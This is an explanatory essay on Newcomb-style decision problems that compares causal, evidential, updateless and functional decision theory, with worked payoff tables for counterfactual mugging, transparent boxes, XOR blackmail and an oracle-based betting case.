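# Counterfactual reasoning about predictors in Newcomb-style decision problems

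## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy that asks how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting such choices has already forecast hers. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

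| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969 as "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In his version both boxes were opaque, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the agent had "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* makes one box transparent to make the case easier to explain without changing its structure. Nozick reported that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer is right.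 In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

### Two ways to calculate

In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether or not the million is there. One act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice before seeing the signal, and it seems odd to act against the advice of someone who has all the facts and is on the agent's side.

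Dominance reasoning can go wrong, however, as an example from Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that he will either pass or not, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. A table like the one above is a safe guide only if the states are independent of the acts, and Schwarz traces the whole disagreement to what "independent" means. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires causal independence, meaning that the act has no influence on which state obtains. The table meets this requirement, since nothing the agent does now affects the forecast. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning which act the agent performs does not change the probabilities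 of the states. The table falls far short of this requirement, because an agent who learns that she is one-boxing has excellent reason to expect a million.

The table cannot settle this by itself. Schmidtz and Wright describe the same situation with the columns relabeled "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates.

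An agent who follows EDT weights each payoff by its probability given the act. Write *c* for the chance that the forecast is right, and suppose for now that *c* is the same whichever act she performs. Then:

- one box: 1,000,000 × *c*
- both boxes: 1,001,000 × (1 − *c*) + 1,000 × *c* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × *c*

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × *c* exceeds 1,001,000, or *c* > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At exactly 0.5005, each choice has an expected payoff of $500,500. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use an accuracy of 75 per cent and get $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. At 99 per cent, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

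The supposition about *c* matters. MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives the general condition. If *p*₁ is the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and *p*₂ the probability given two-boxing, EDT favours one box when 1,000,000 × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) is greater than 1,000. A predictor can have a good overall record without meeting this condition. For example, if nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 90 per cent of the time. But *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both zero, so an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes. Her choice depends on the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂, which is large by stipulation in the standard problem.

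An agent who follows CDT evaluates both acts with a single probability *q*, her confidence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. If *q* is 1 per cent, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Some philosophers think that a perfect predictor would change this, since the agent would then in effect be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Weirich replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an agent who one-boxes and collects her certain million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

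One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Schwarz gives the usual reply, which is that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but flying business class is not a way to get rich. The one-boxers who left with $1,000,000 had a choice between that and $1,001,000, while the two-boxers who left with $1,000 had a choice between that and nothing. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gives them better options, even though they choose the worse of the two.

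Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the reply in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argues that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, so she need only be someone who chooses one box, whatever her reasoning. This objection seems right about the airline comparison, because wealth comes before the ticket purchase and does not depend on any forecast of it. But it does not answer the two-boxer's main point, which is that the forecast has already been made by the time the agent deliberates.

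### Acts and policies

The theories disagree partly about whether to evaluate acts or policies. An act is the single choice the agent makes in her actual situation. A policy, or disposition, is a rule for what she would do in each situation she might face, including those that never arise.

As Yudkowsky notes, causal decision theorists agree that an agent who could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her should do so, because the binding would then cause the million to appear. Weirich grants that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but holds that the resulting one-boxing is irrational. James Joyce, in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000. Joyce sees no inconsistency in this, because Rachel can want the options that the other type gets without approving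 of that type's choice. Yudkowsky finds this position unstable. He argues that only a choice separates Rachel from the million, and that an agent who envies someone else's mere choice should make that choice herself.

Cooper and colleagues judge a policy *ex ante*, by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to before she faced the problem. One-boxing wins by that standard, though it can matter how early she judges the policy. Suppose the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who starts planning at twenty is too late to cause a favourable forecast, so she will plan to take both boxes. For one-boxing to win in every version of the problem, the agent must judge policies from a standpoint earlier than any she occupied, or else score them by the evidence they provide, as Cooper and colleagues do.

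In the standard problem, the agent sees nothing that depends on the forecast before she chooses, so her policy specifies a single act and is easy to confuse with it. The difference is clearer when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. An agent who sees a full box already knows the forecast, so her act gives her no further evidence about it, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. But an agent with that policy will rarely see a full box. Leaving the $1,000 behind is worth nearly $1 million as a policy, even though an agent who does so in front of a full box gives up $1,000.

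### Three readings of "if I do this"

Calculating the expected value of any action requires the probability of each outcome *if* the agent takes that action. This "if" can be read as evidential, causal, or about the agent's disposition.

On the evidential reading, the agent imagines learning that she takes one box and infers that the opaque box is probably full. The causal reading goes back to Robert Stalnaker, who proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent should use the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing." Since her act does not cause the forecast, this is just the probability that the forecast was one-boxing, which is the same for either act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published the idea in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in bringing about what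 the agent wants, and argued that rational choice should be based on efficacy.

On the dispositional reading, the agent supposes that she is someone who takes one box in this situation. The predictor made its forecast by working out what sort of agent she is, so under this supposition the forecast would have been different.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents all three theories on one diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the prediction, the payoff and the decision rule that produces the decision. The prediction depends on the rule. In EDT, the agent conditions on her decision, so she learns about her rule and, through it, about the prediction. In CDT, she intervenes on the decision, setting it as though from outside. This cuts the decision's link with the rule, so the prediction doesn't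 change. In the third theory, she intervenes on the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

Two theories build on the dispositional reading. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy that was best according to the probabilities she held before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation she has made. UDT grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which proposed a decision program that never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it observes.

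Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that two processes that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, much as two working calculators give the same sum without either causing the other's answer.

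The dispositional reading of Newcomb's problem differs from the evidential one, even though FDT and EDT both take one box. The two theories disagree in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and freedom from cancer at $1,000,000, matching the stakes in Newcomb's problem. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so on the standard version of EDT the agent abstains. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of how she decides, and her algorithm's output does not affect whether she has it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accordingly place FDT structurally very close to CDT. Both kinds of agent hold fixed whatever they cannot influence, but the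 theories differ over whether that influence starts at the act or at the procedure behind it, and over whether it has to be causal.

### A sure payment against a prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a certain $1,000 in addition to whatever the predictor left her. In the harder cases, she must choose between a small sure payment, say $40, that does not depend on any forecast, and a gamble on something a predictor has influenced, such as the contents of a box or the truth of an announcement. The sure option may also be a cost, such as paying $100 to avoid a danger.

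A CDT agent asks how good the gamble is now, given everything she has observed. An EDT agent asks the same but also accounts for what her own choice would reveal. An agent who reasons about policies also asks what the predictor would have said or done if she had been disposed to choose differently. Suppose the predictor puts money in a box only for agents who would leave the box and take $40 instead. Then $40 may be the most that any policy could earn her, even when the box is full.

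Whether such a thought can justify taking the sure payment depends partly on whether "would have" has a definite meaning here. The predictor has already made its forecast. If the agent runs on fixed rules, she was only ever going to do one thing, and it is contradictory to suppose that the same rules gave a different result on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

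## Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent who reasons about policies decides what she would do for every observation she might make, and only then looks up the action for the observation she has actually made. The calculation has four steps.

1. List the possible observations, such as "the box is full" and "the box is empty".
2. List the policies. A policy assigns one act to each observation, so two acts and two observations give four policies, while two acts and ten observations give 1,024.
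3. For each policy, go through the possible states of the world. Work out what the predictor does in that state when it faces an agent with that policy, what she then observes, what she does, and what she receives.
4. Average the payoffs, weighting each state by the probability the agent gave it before she observed anything.

As a formula, the value of a policy *π* is

V(*π*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *π*)

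The sum runs over the states of the world *w*. P(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and U(*w*, *π*) is the payoff in *w* to an agent who follows *π*. The agent picks the policy with the highest value and performs the act that policy assigns to her actual observation. Her policy must not affect the states, which can include how a coin lands or whether the predictor errs on this occasion. An agent who evaluates acts would replace P(*w*) with P(*w* | *o*), the probability of *w* given her observation *o*, giving no weight to states that *o* rules out.

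Updateless decision theory follows this procedure. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai treated the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. The agent considers how the larger program would run if her own program returned each possible output. In Dai's original version, she picked the best output for the input she had received. In 2010 Dai amended it so that she picks a policy, which is a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out both versions formally as UDT1 and UDT1.1.

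The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* uses an example to show why the amendment matters. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her either $10 or $20. A simulation determines what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. Under UDT1.1 she compares four policies. Always choosing $20 pays $20, always choosing $10 pays $10, and both mixed policies pay nothing, so she chooses $20. Under UDT1 she considers only the side she has seen, so she must estimate what she would have chosen on the other. If she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that she would have chosen $10 there, choosing $10 here has the higher expected payoff.

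In McAllister's notation, the value of a mapping *f* is the sum of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*) over complete histories *E*. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the world would run through history *E* if the agent implemented *f*. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left how it works as an open problem. Any difficulty about what a predictor would have done is therefore part of that problem. The three cases below avoid the difficulty by stipulating how the predictor responds to each policy.

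Despite the name, an updateless agent often acts just as an updating agent would. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and she is scored for accuracy. What she would say after one sequence of draws doesn't affect her score after a different sequence, so she can choose the best answer for each sequence separately. That answer is the proportion of red balls among those still in the urn. Choosing a policy can lead to different acts from choosing each act after updating when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, or when her policy affects which observation she makes. Predictors can create both situations.

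### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor called Omega, which is perfectly honest and can work out what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks her for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the game and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again. She could not have committed to paying in advance, because she knew nothing about the game until after the toss.

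*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009, about five months before Dai's. Dai's post used the problem as its first example. Only the agent's response to tails matters, so there are two policies to compare.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average payoff for paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Paying is still the better policy if Omega is imperfect, as long as its predictions are right with a probability *c* above 0.505, whichever policy she has. With a perfect Omega and a biased coin, paying is better as long as heads had a chance of about 1 per cent or more.

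Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying the $100 does not cause anything good. It isn't evidence of anything good either, since the agent already knows how the coin landed. Both CDT and EDT therefore lead her to refuse. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so there is practically no parallel branch of the world where a version of her collects the $10,000 and offsets her loss.

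CDT and EDT would both have the agent agree to the deal beforehand, but according to LessWrong they differ on how late she would still agree. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running the copy. A CDT agent who can commit herself before the scan will commit to paying, because the copy will then have the same commitment. After the scan she will refuse, even while the coin is still in the air, because she can no longer influence the copy. An EDT agent will still commit after the scan, because she takes her own commitment as evidence of what the copy will do. She will refuse only once she learns that the coin landed tails.

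LessWrong also notes that an agent who is unsure whether she is the real agent might pay for a reason that does not involve policies. Suppose Omega simulates her whenever the coin lands heads, to see what she would do on tails. An agent who hears the request then has an even chance of being the simulated one. Paying costs $100 if she is real and causes Omega to hand over $10,000 if she is simulated. If she cares about the real agent's money in both cases, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under CDT, the same as before.

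Cooper and colleagues study how far this method extends. In the standard Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent who gives even odds to being in the predictor's simulation finds one-boxing better by $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs about being simulated make the best policy acceptable to CDT whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. If it varies in jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about being simulated will always make the best policy acceptable. The method is most convincing when the predictor actually runs a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even when there is no simulation, but this is a stronger assumption.

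A commenter on Nesov's post showed that the policy calculation also has a weakness, using a second predictor called No-mega. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega, and asks for nothing. Suppose that an agent will meet exactly one of the two, and that *p* is the probability of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 33 per cent. If the two predictors seem equally likely in advance, the agent should refuse.

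One commenter replied that Omega's existence is certain once it has appeared, while No-mega's remains unlikely. Another objected that an updateless agent should not revise her probabilities this way. The objection seems right. When Omega appears, the agent learns which part of her policy to carry out, but the policy's value still depends on how likely she thought each predictor was at the start. Nesov's figure of $4,950 assumes that nothing else rewards or punishes people for how they would answer Omega. That assumption is reasonable in a thought experiment, but an agent in the real world would need some reason to believe it.

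### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent's policy affects what she sees, whereas in counterfactual mugging it has no effect on whether Omega asks her for money. The predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies.

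| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Payoff if the predictor is right | Payoff if the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor never considers what the agent would do in front of an empty box, so leaving the $1,000 there can only lose her money. That eliminates two of the policies. Write *c* for the probability that the predictor is right. The values of the remaining two are:

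- leave the $1,000 only if the box is full: 1,000,000 × *c* + 1,000 × (1 − *c*) = 1,000 + 999,000 × *c*
- always take the $1,000: 1,000 × *c* + 1,001,000 × (1 − *c*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × *c*

Leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is the better policy if 1,999,000 × *c* exceeds 1,000,000, or *c* > 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.5005 for opaque boxes because an agent who sees that the box is empty can still take the $1,000, so she gives it up only when she gets the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is worth $990,010 on average, and the policy of always taking it is worth $11,000.

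Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should take one box even when she can already see that it is full and gives up $1,000 by doing so. They point out that the predictor examined the same reasoning she is now going through when deciding whether to fill the box. If this reasoning led her to take both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty box now. She therefore imagines seeing an empty box, although hers is full, and lets that guide her choice.

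One argument for choosing a policy instead of an act is that an agent who follows the best policy has no reason to avoid information. An EDT agent takes one box when she can't see the contents and two when she can. A predictor who knows this will leave out the large prize if she can see, so she would pay to be blindfolded. It seems wrong that a rational agent should expect to be worse off for learning something true and relevant.

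Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying. The structure matches the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million, yet some people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because death in the desert is vivid and cheating someone who saved your life feels immoral. If the two cases are equivalent, one of these intuitions must be wrong, but the comparison alone doesn't settle which. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* maintains that it is rational to take both transparent boxes, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

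### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging and the transparent boxes, an agent does better if it is willing to give up a small certain sum. In XOR blackmail, the better policy is to keep the money. XOR stands for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter in two cases only, when there are no termites and she will pay, and when there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the chance of termites is 1 per cent.

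| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy by $990. If the chance of termites is *p*, the advantage is $1,000 × (1 − *p*), so refusing is better whenever the house might be free of termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, also ranks refusing first, but it puts the cost of paying slightly higher because it includes the $1,000 payment even when the agent has termites and no letter comes.

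An EDT agent pays. Given that she has the letter, she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, and has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she still prefers to pay even if she is sure that she will, so EDT can't be defended here by the argument, often made by its defenders, that an agent who knows her own motives will stop treating her acts as evidence about the world.

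Imagine a hundred homeowners with the same policy, one of whom has termites. If their policy is to pay, the predictor sends 99 letters, all to sound houses, and collects $99,000. If their policy is to refuse, it sends one letter, to the house with termites, and collects nothing. The policy determines which houses get letters, but exactly one house has termites either way. Everyone who pays has a sound house, but only because the predictor didn't write to the homeowner with termites.

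An EDT agent still pays if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, provided its errors are independent of whether there are termites. Among agents who get the letter, the chance of termites is then about 1 in 10,000 for those who pay and 1 in 2 for those who refuse. At 51 per cent accuracy, the difference between these chances shrinks to about 0.08 percentage points. This difference is worth roughly $790, less than the $1,000 payment, so she refuses. At the same accuracy, she would pay if the termites cost $2,000,000. Refusing is the better policy in all these cases.

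*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier version of the case with larger stakes. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a similar message asking for $100 million. By the same arithmetic, a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million. An EDT agent that gets the message will pay, so the researcher can expect to send the message 99.6 per cent of the time.

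Policy reasoning sometimes favours paying a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the agent sends $1,000, and she starts the program only when she predicts that the agent will pay, so the agent's policy affects whether she faces the threat. An agent who would pay always faces it and always loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse faces it only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay, but then she loses $1,000,000. If the blackmailer makes this mistake 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. If the rate is above 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so policy reasoning favours paying.

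### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares returned to the termite letter in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The letter may or may not come, and the house may or may not have termites, which makes four situations. An accurate predictor leaves only two of them open to any given agent. An agent who would refuse to pay either gets the letter and has termites, or gets no letter and has none. One who would pay either gets the letter and has no termites, or gets no letter and has them. In Soares's account, the agent's decision procedure determines which pair is consistent and which is contradictory. Termites are equally likely in both pairs, so she is only deciding whether to pay $1,000 to have the letter come when the house is sound rather than when it has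 termites.

Soares thinks that all choice works like this. An agent who follows a fixed procedure will perform one particular act, and every other act she considers is inconsistent with that procedure. A good procedure is meant to make the bad outcomes the inconsistent ones. Soares illustrates this with an agent who can take either $1 or $100. She is supposed to know that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1, and this claim about her stays true. CDT and FDT agents simply take the $100, so the claim was never true of them.

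The correspondent accepts that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but thinks this changes once the agent has the letter. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent who has the letter and pays cannot have termites, since that would contradict the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore seems able to decide whether she has termites, and $1,000 is a small price for not having them.

Soares argues that the letter changes nothing, because paying has no effect on the termites. An agent who pays wastes $1,000, whatever she has learned. Soares adds that she should reason as though she doesn't yet know whether her situation is consistent. To make its forecast, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse even there, that situation cannot occur, and the predictor can write to her only when she has termites. Soares writes that "forcing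 the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that she will never catch the predictor in an actual mistake because her refusal rules out the situation in which it would make one.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying has no causal effect on the termites, and she doesn't have to think about policies to reach that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come, which means that an infallible predictor would have made an error, while the FDT agent thinks the letter would not have come. Both save their $1,000, so XOR blackmail is a good argument against EDT but does little to show that agents should evaluate policies.

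The correspondent's worry is more serious in the other two cases. An agent who faces a full transparent box is causally better off taking the extra $1,000, and one who has seen the coin land tails is causally better off keeping her $100. Her only reason to give up the money is what the predictor would have done, or shown her, if she had been disposed to keep it.

The correspondent also says that an agent who cares only about her own life from now on should do what is best given everything she knows, even if a different procedure was best at the outset. Soares replies that anyone who can keep commitments has reason to commit now to following the best policy in all problems that begin in the future. A CDT agent can accept this but will make an exception for problems that have already begun. MIRI gives an example of how costly this exception could be. A researcher has obtained the source code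 of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system has time to rewrite itself as one that would refuse, but CDT gives it no reason to, because the researcher already has the original code. So it remains a system that pays, and the researcher releases the virus. Soares concedes that no argument of this kind could move a true CDT agent, whose position is internally consistent. The example can sway only people who have not yet settled on a theory.

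## Announcements that depend on how the listener would respond

The truth of the letter in XOR blackmail depends partly on what the reader does next. The truth of most announcements, such as "It will rain tonight", doesn't depend on the listener's response. But if a predictor tells an agent something about her own result, such as whether she will win a bet she has yet to place, whether the announcement is true can depend on what she does after hearing it. An announcement is self-consistent if it comes true given the agent's response to it. A predictor that tells only the truth can make only self-consistent announcements, so two agents with different dispositions may hear different announcements before the same game.

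An announcement that depends on how the agent would respond is hard for her to use, because it carries information about both the world and her response, and she can't separate the two while she is still deciding.

### The baseball bet

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of them. Before each game the agent must place one of two bets.

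| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

With no other information, she should bet on the Yankees. But before she bets, an oracle that perfectly foresees both her choice and the result tells her whether she will win her bet. If it says she will win, a Yankees bet pays $1 and a Red Sox bet pays $2. If it says she will lose, a Yankees bet costs $2 and a Red Sox bet costs $1. The Red Sox bet looks better by $1 in both cases, so an EDT agent places it before every game and loses 70 cents a game on average.

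A gambler can make a similar mistake without an oracle. If he divides the possibilities into winning and losing his bet, and assumes that their probabilities are the same whichever bet he places, the Red Sox bet comes out ahead whatever those probabilities are. Arntzenius traces the error to the choice of states: 90 per cent of Yankees bets win and only 10 per cent of Red Sox bets do, so whether he wins depends on which bet he places. The student who decided that studying was pointless, since he would either pass or not, made the same error. An agent who follows EDT normally avoids it, because she weights each payoff by its probability given the act. But once the oracle has told her whether she will win, her probability of winning is the same for both bets, either 1 or 0, so the weighting no longer helps.

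In Newcomb's problem, a friend who has looked inside the boxes always advises taking both. A friend who had overheard the oracle, and reasoned as the EDT agent does, would likewise always advise betting on the Red Sox. But the box has the same contents whichever choice the agent makes now, whereas "you will win" may be true only because of the bet she is about to place.

A CDT agent asks how likely each team is to win, since her bet has no effect on the game. Arntzenius assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will place, so she learns nothing about the teams from hearing that she will win or lose. She remains 90 per cent confident that the Yankees will win, bets on them, and gains $0.70 on average.

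Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, shows how much depends on that assumption. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the Yankees will win. A Yankees bet is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, and a Red Sox bet is worth 2 − 3*p*, so she prefers the Yankees when *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose she has heard that she will lose. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. Expecting to bet on the Red Sox makes the Yankees the better bet for the same reason, so she can't settle on either. If she hears "you will win" instead, whichever bet she expects to place looks like the right one. A CDT agent who knows how she makes decisions therefore can't count on earning the 70 cents.

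### Which announcements can be true

An agent who reasons about policies assigns a bet to each announcement, which gives four policies. For each policy and each result, she can test whether each announcement would be true if the oracle made it. Suppose she always bets on the Yankees and they are going to win. She would win her bet whichever announcement the oracle made, so "win" would be true and "lose" would be false. Only "win" is therefore self-consistent. The table lists every self-consistent announcement and what she receives after it.

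| If told "win" | If told "lose" | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "win" (+$1) | "lose" (−$2) | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "lose" (−$1) | "win" (+$2) | −$0.70 |
| Yankees | Red Sox | "win" (+$1) or "lose" (−$1) | none | not settled |
| Red Sox | Yankees | none | "win" (+$2) or "lose" (−$2) | not settled |

If an agent always places the same bet, the oracle can make only one true announcement before each game. Always betting on the Yankees is better than always betting on the Red Sox by $1.40 a game. But it commits her to betting on the Yankees even after the oracle says "you will lose", when she is sure to lose $2 and betting on the Red Sox seems to limit the loss to $1. She accepts the larger loss because an agent disposed to switch would have heard a different announcement, or none. Arntzenius would recommend the same bet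 for a different reason. In the same paper, he calls it insane to leave money in a transparent box because a predictor rewards people who do.

The two mixed policies have no definite value without further rules. If both announcements are self-consistent, the oracle needs a way to choose between them. If neither is, it has to stay silent, and the agent needs a plan for silence. Suppose the oracle speaks whenever it can do so truthfully, and the agent has to bet even if it says nothing. Her average is then as follows.

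| Policy | Bet on silence | Oracle says "win" when both are true | Oracle says "lose" when both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees if "win", Red Sox if "lose" | Red Sox | +$1.10 | −$0.70 |
| Yankees if "win", Red Sox if "lose" | Yankees | +$0.70 | −$1.10 |
| Red Sox if "win", Yankees if "lose" | Yankees | +$1.10 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox if "win", Yankees if "lose" | Red Sox | −$0.70 | −$1.10 |

In the first row, when the Yankees are going to win, the oracle says "win", and she bets on them and gains $1. When the Red Sox are going to win, the oracle can't speak, so she can infer from its silence that they will win, and she collects $2. Her average gain is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $2 = $1.10. A gambler who knew every result in advance would earn the same amount, so no policy can beat it. In the third row, she can infer from silence that the Yankees will win, and her average is the same.

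Under these rules the policy in the third row never does worse than always betting on the Yankees. If the oracle tosses a fair coin whenever both announcements are true, the policy averages $0.90. It has this advantage only because the oracle can say nothing. In Arntzenius's description the oracle makes an announcement before every game. An agent with a mixed policy could not be in that situation, because before some games neither announcement would be true. Always betting on the Yankees is the best of the policies that fit the case as he describes it.

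### Whether the prediction covers the other bet

Chris Leong, in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, argues that a prediction has to hold only in the world that occurs. On this view, the mistake in the Red Sox reasoning is to assume that the oracle would also have been right if the agent had placed the other bet. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win, and that the agent will bet on them if it tells her she will win. It can then safely tell her she will win without knowing what would follow a bet on the Red Sox. If she had been disposed to respond by betting on the Red Sox, the oracle would not have told her that.

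Listing three facts makes the disagreement clearer: the oracle said "win", what it said is true, and the Yankees will win the game. All three hold if the agent bets on the Yankees. If she considers betting on the Red Sox instead, she has to give up one of them.

- An EDT agent keeps the announcement and its truth, and concludes that the Red Sox would win the game.
- A CDT agent keeps the announcement and the Yankees' win, and concludes that the oracle would be wrong.
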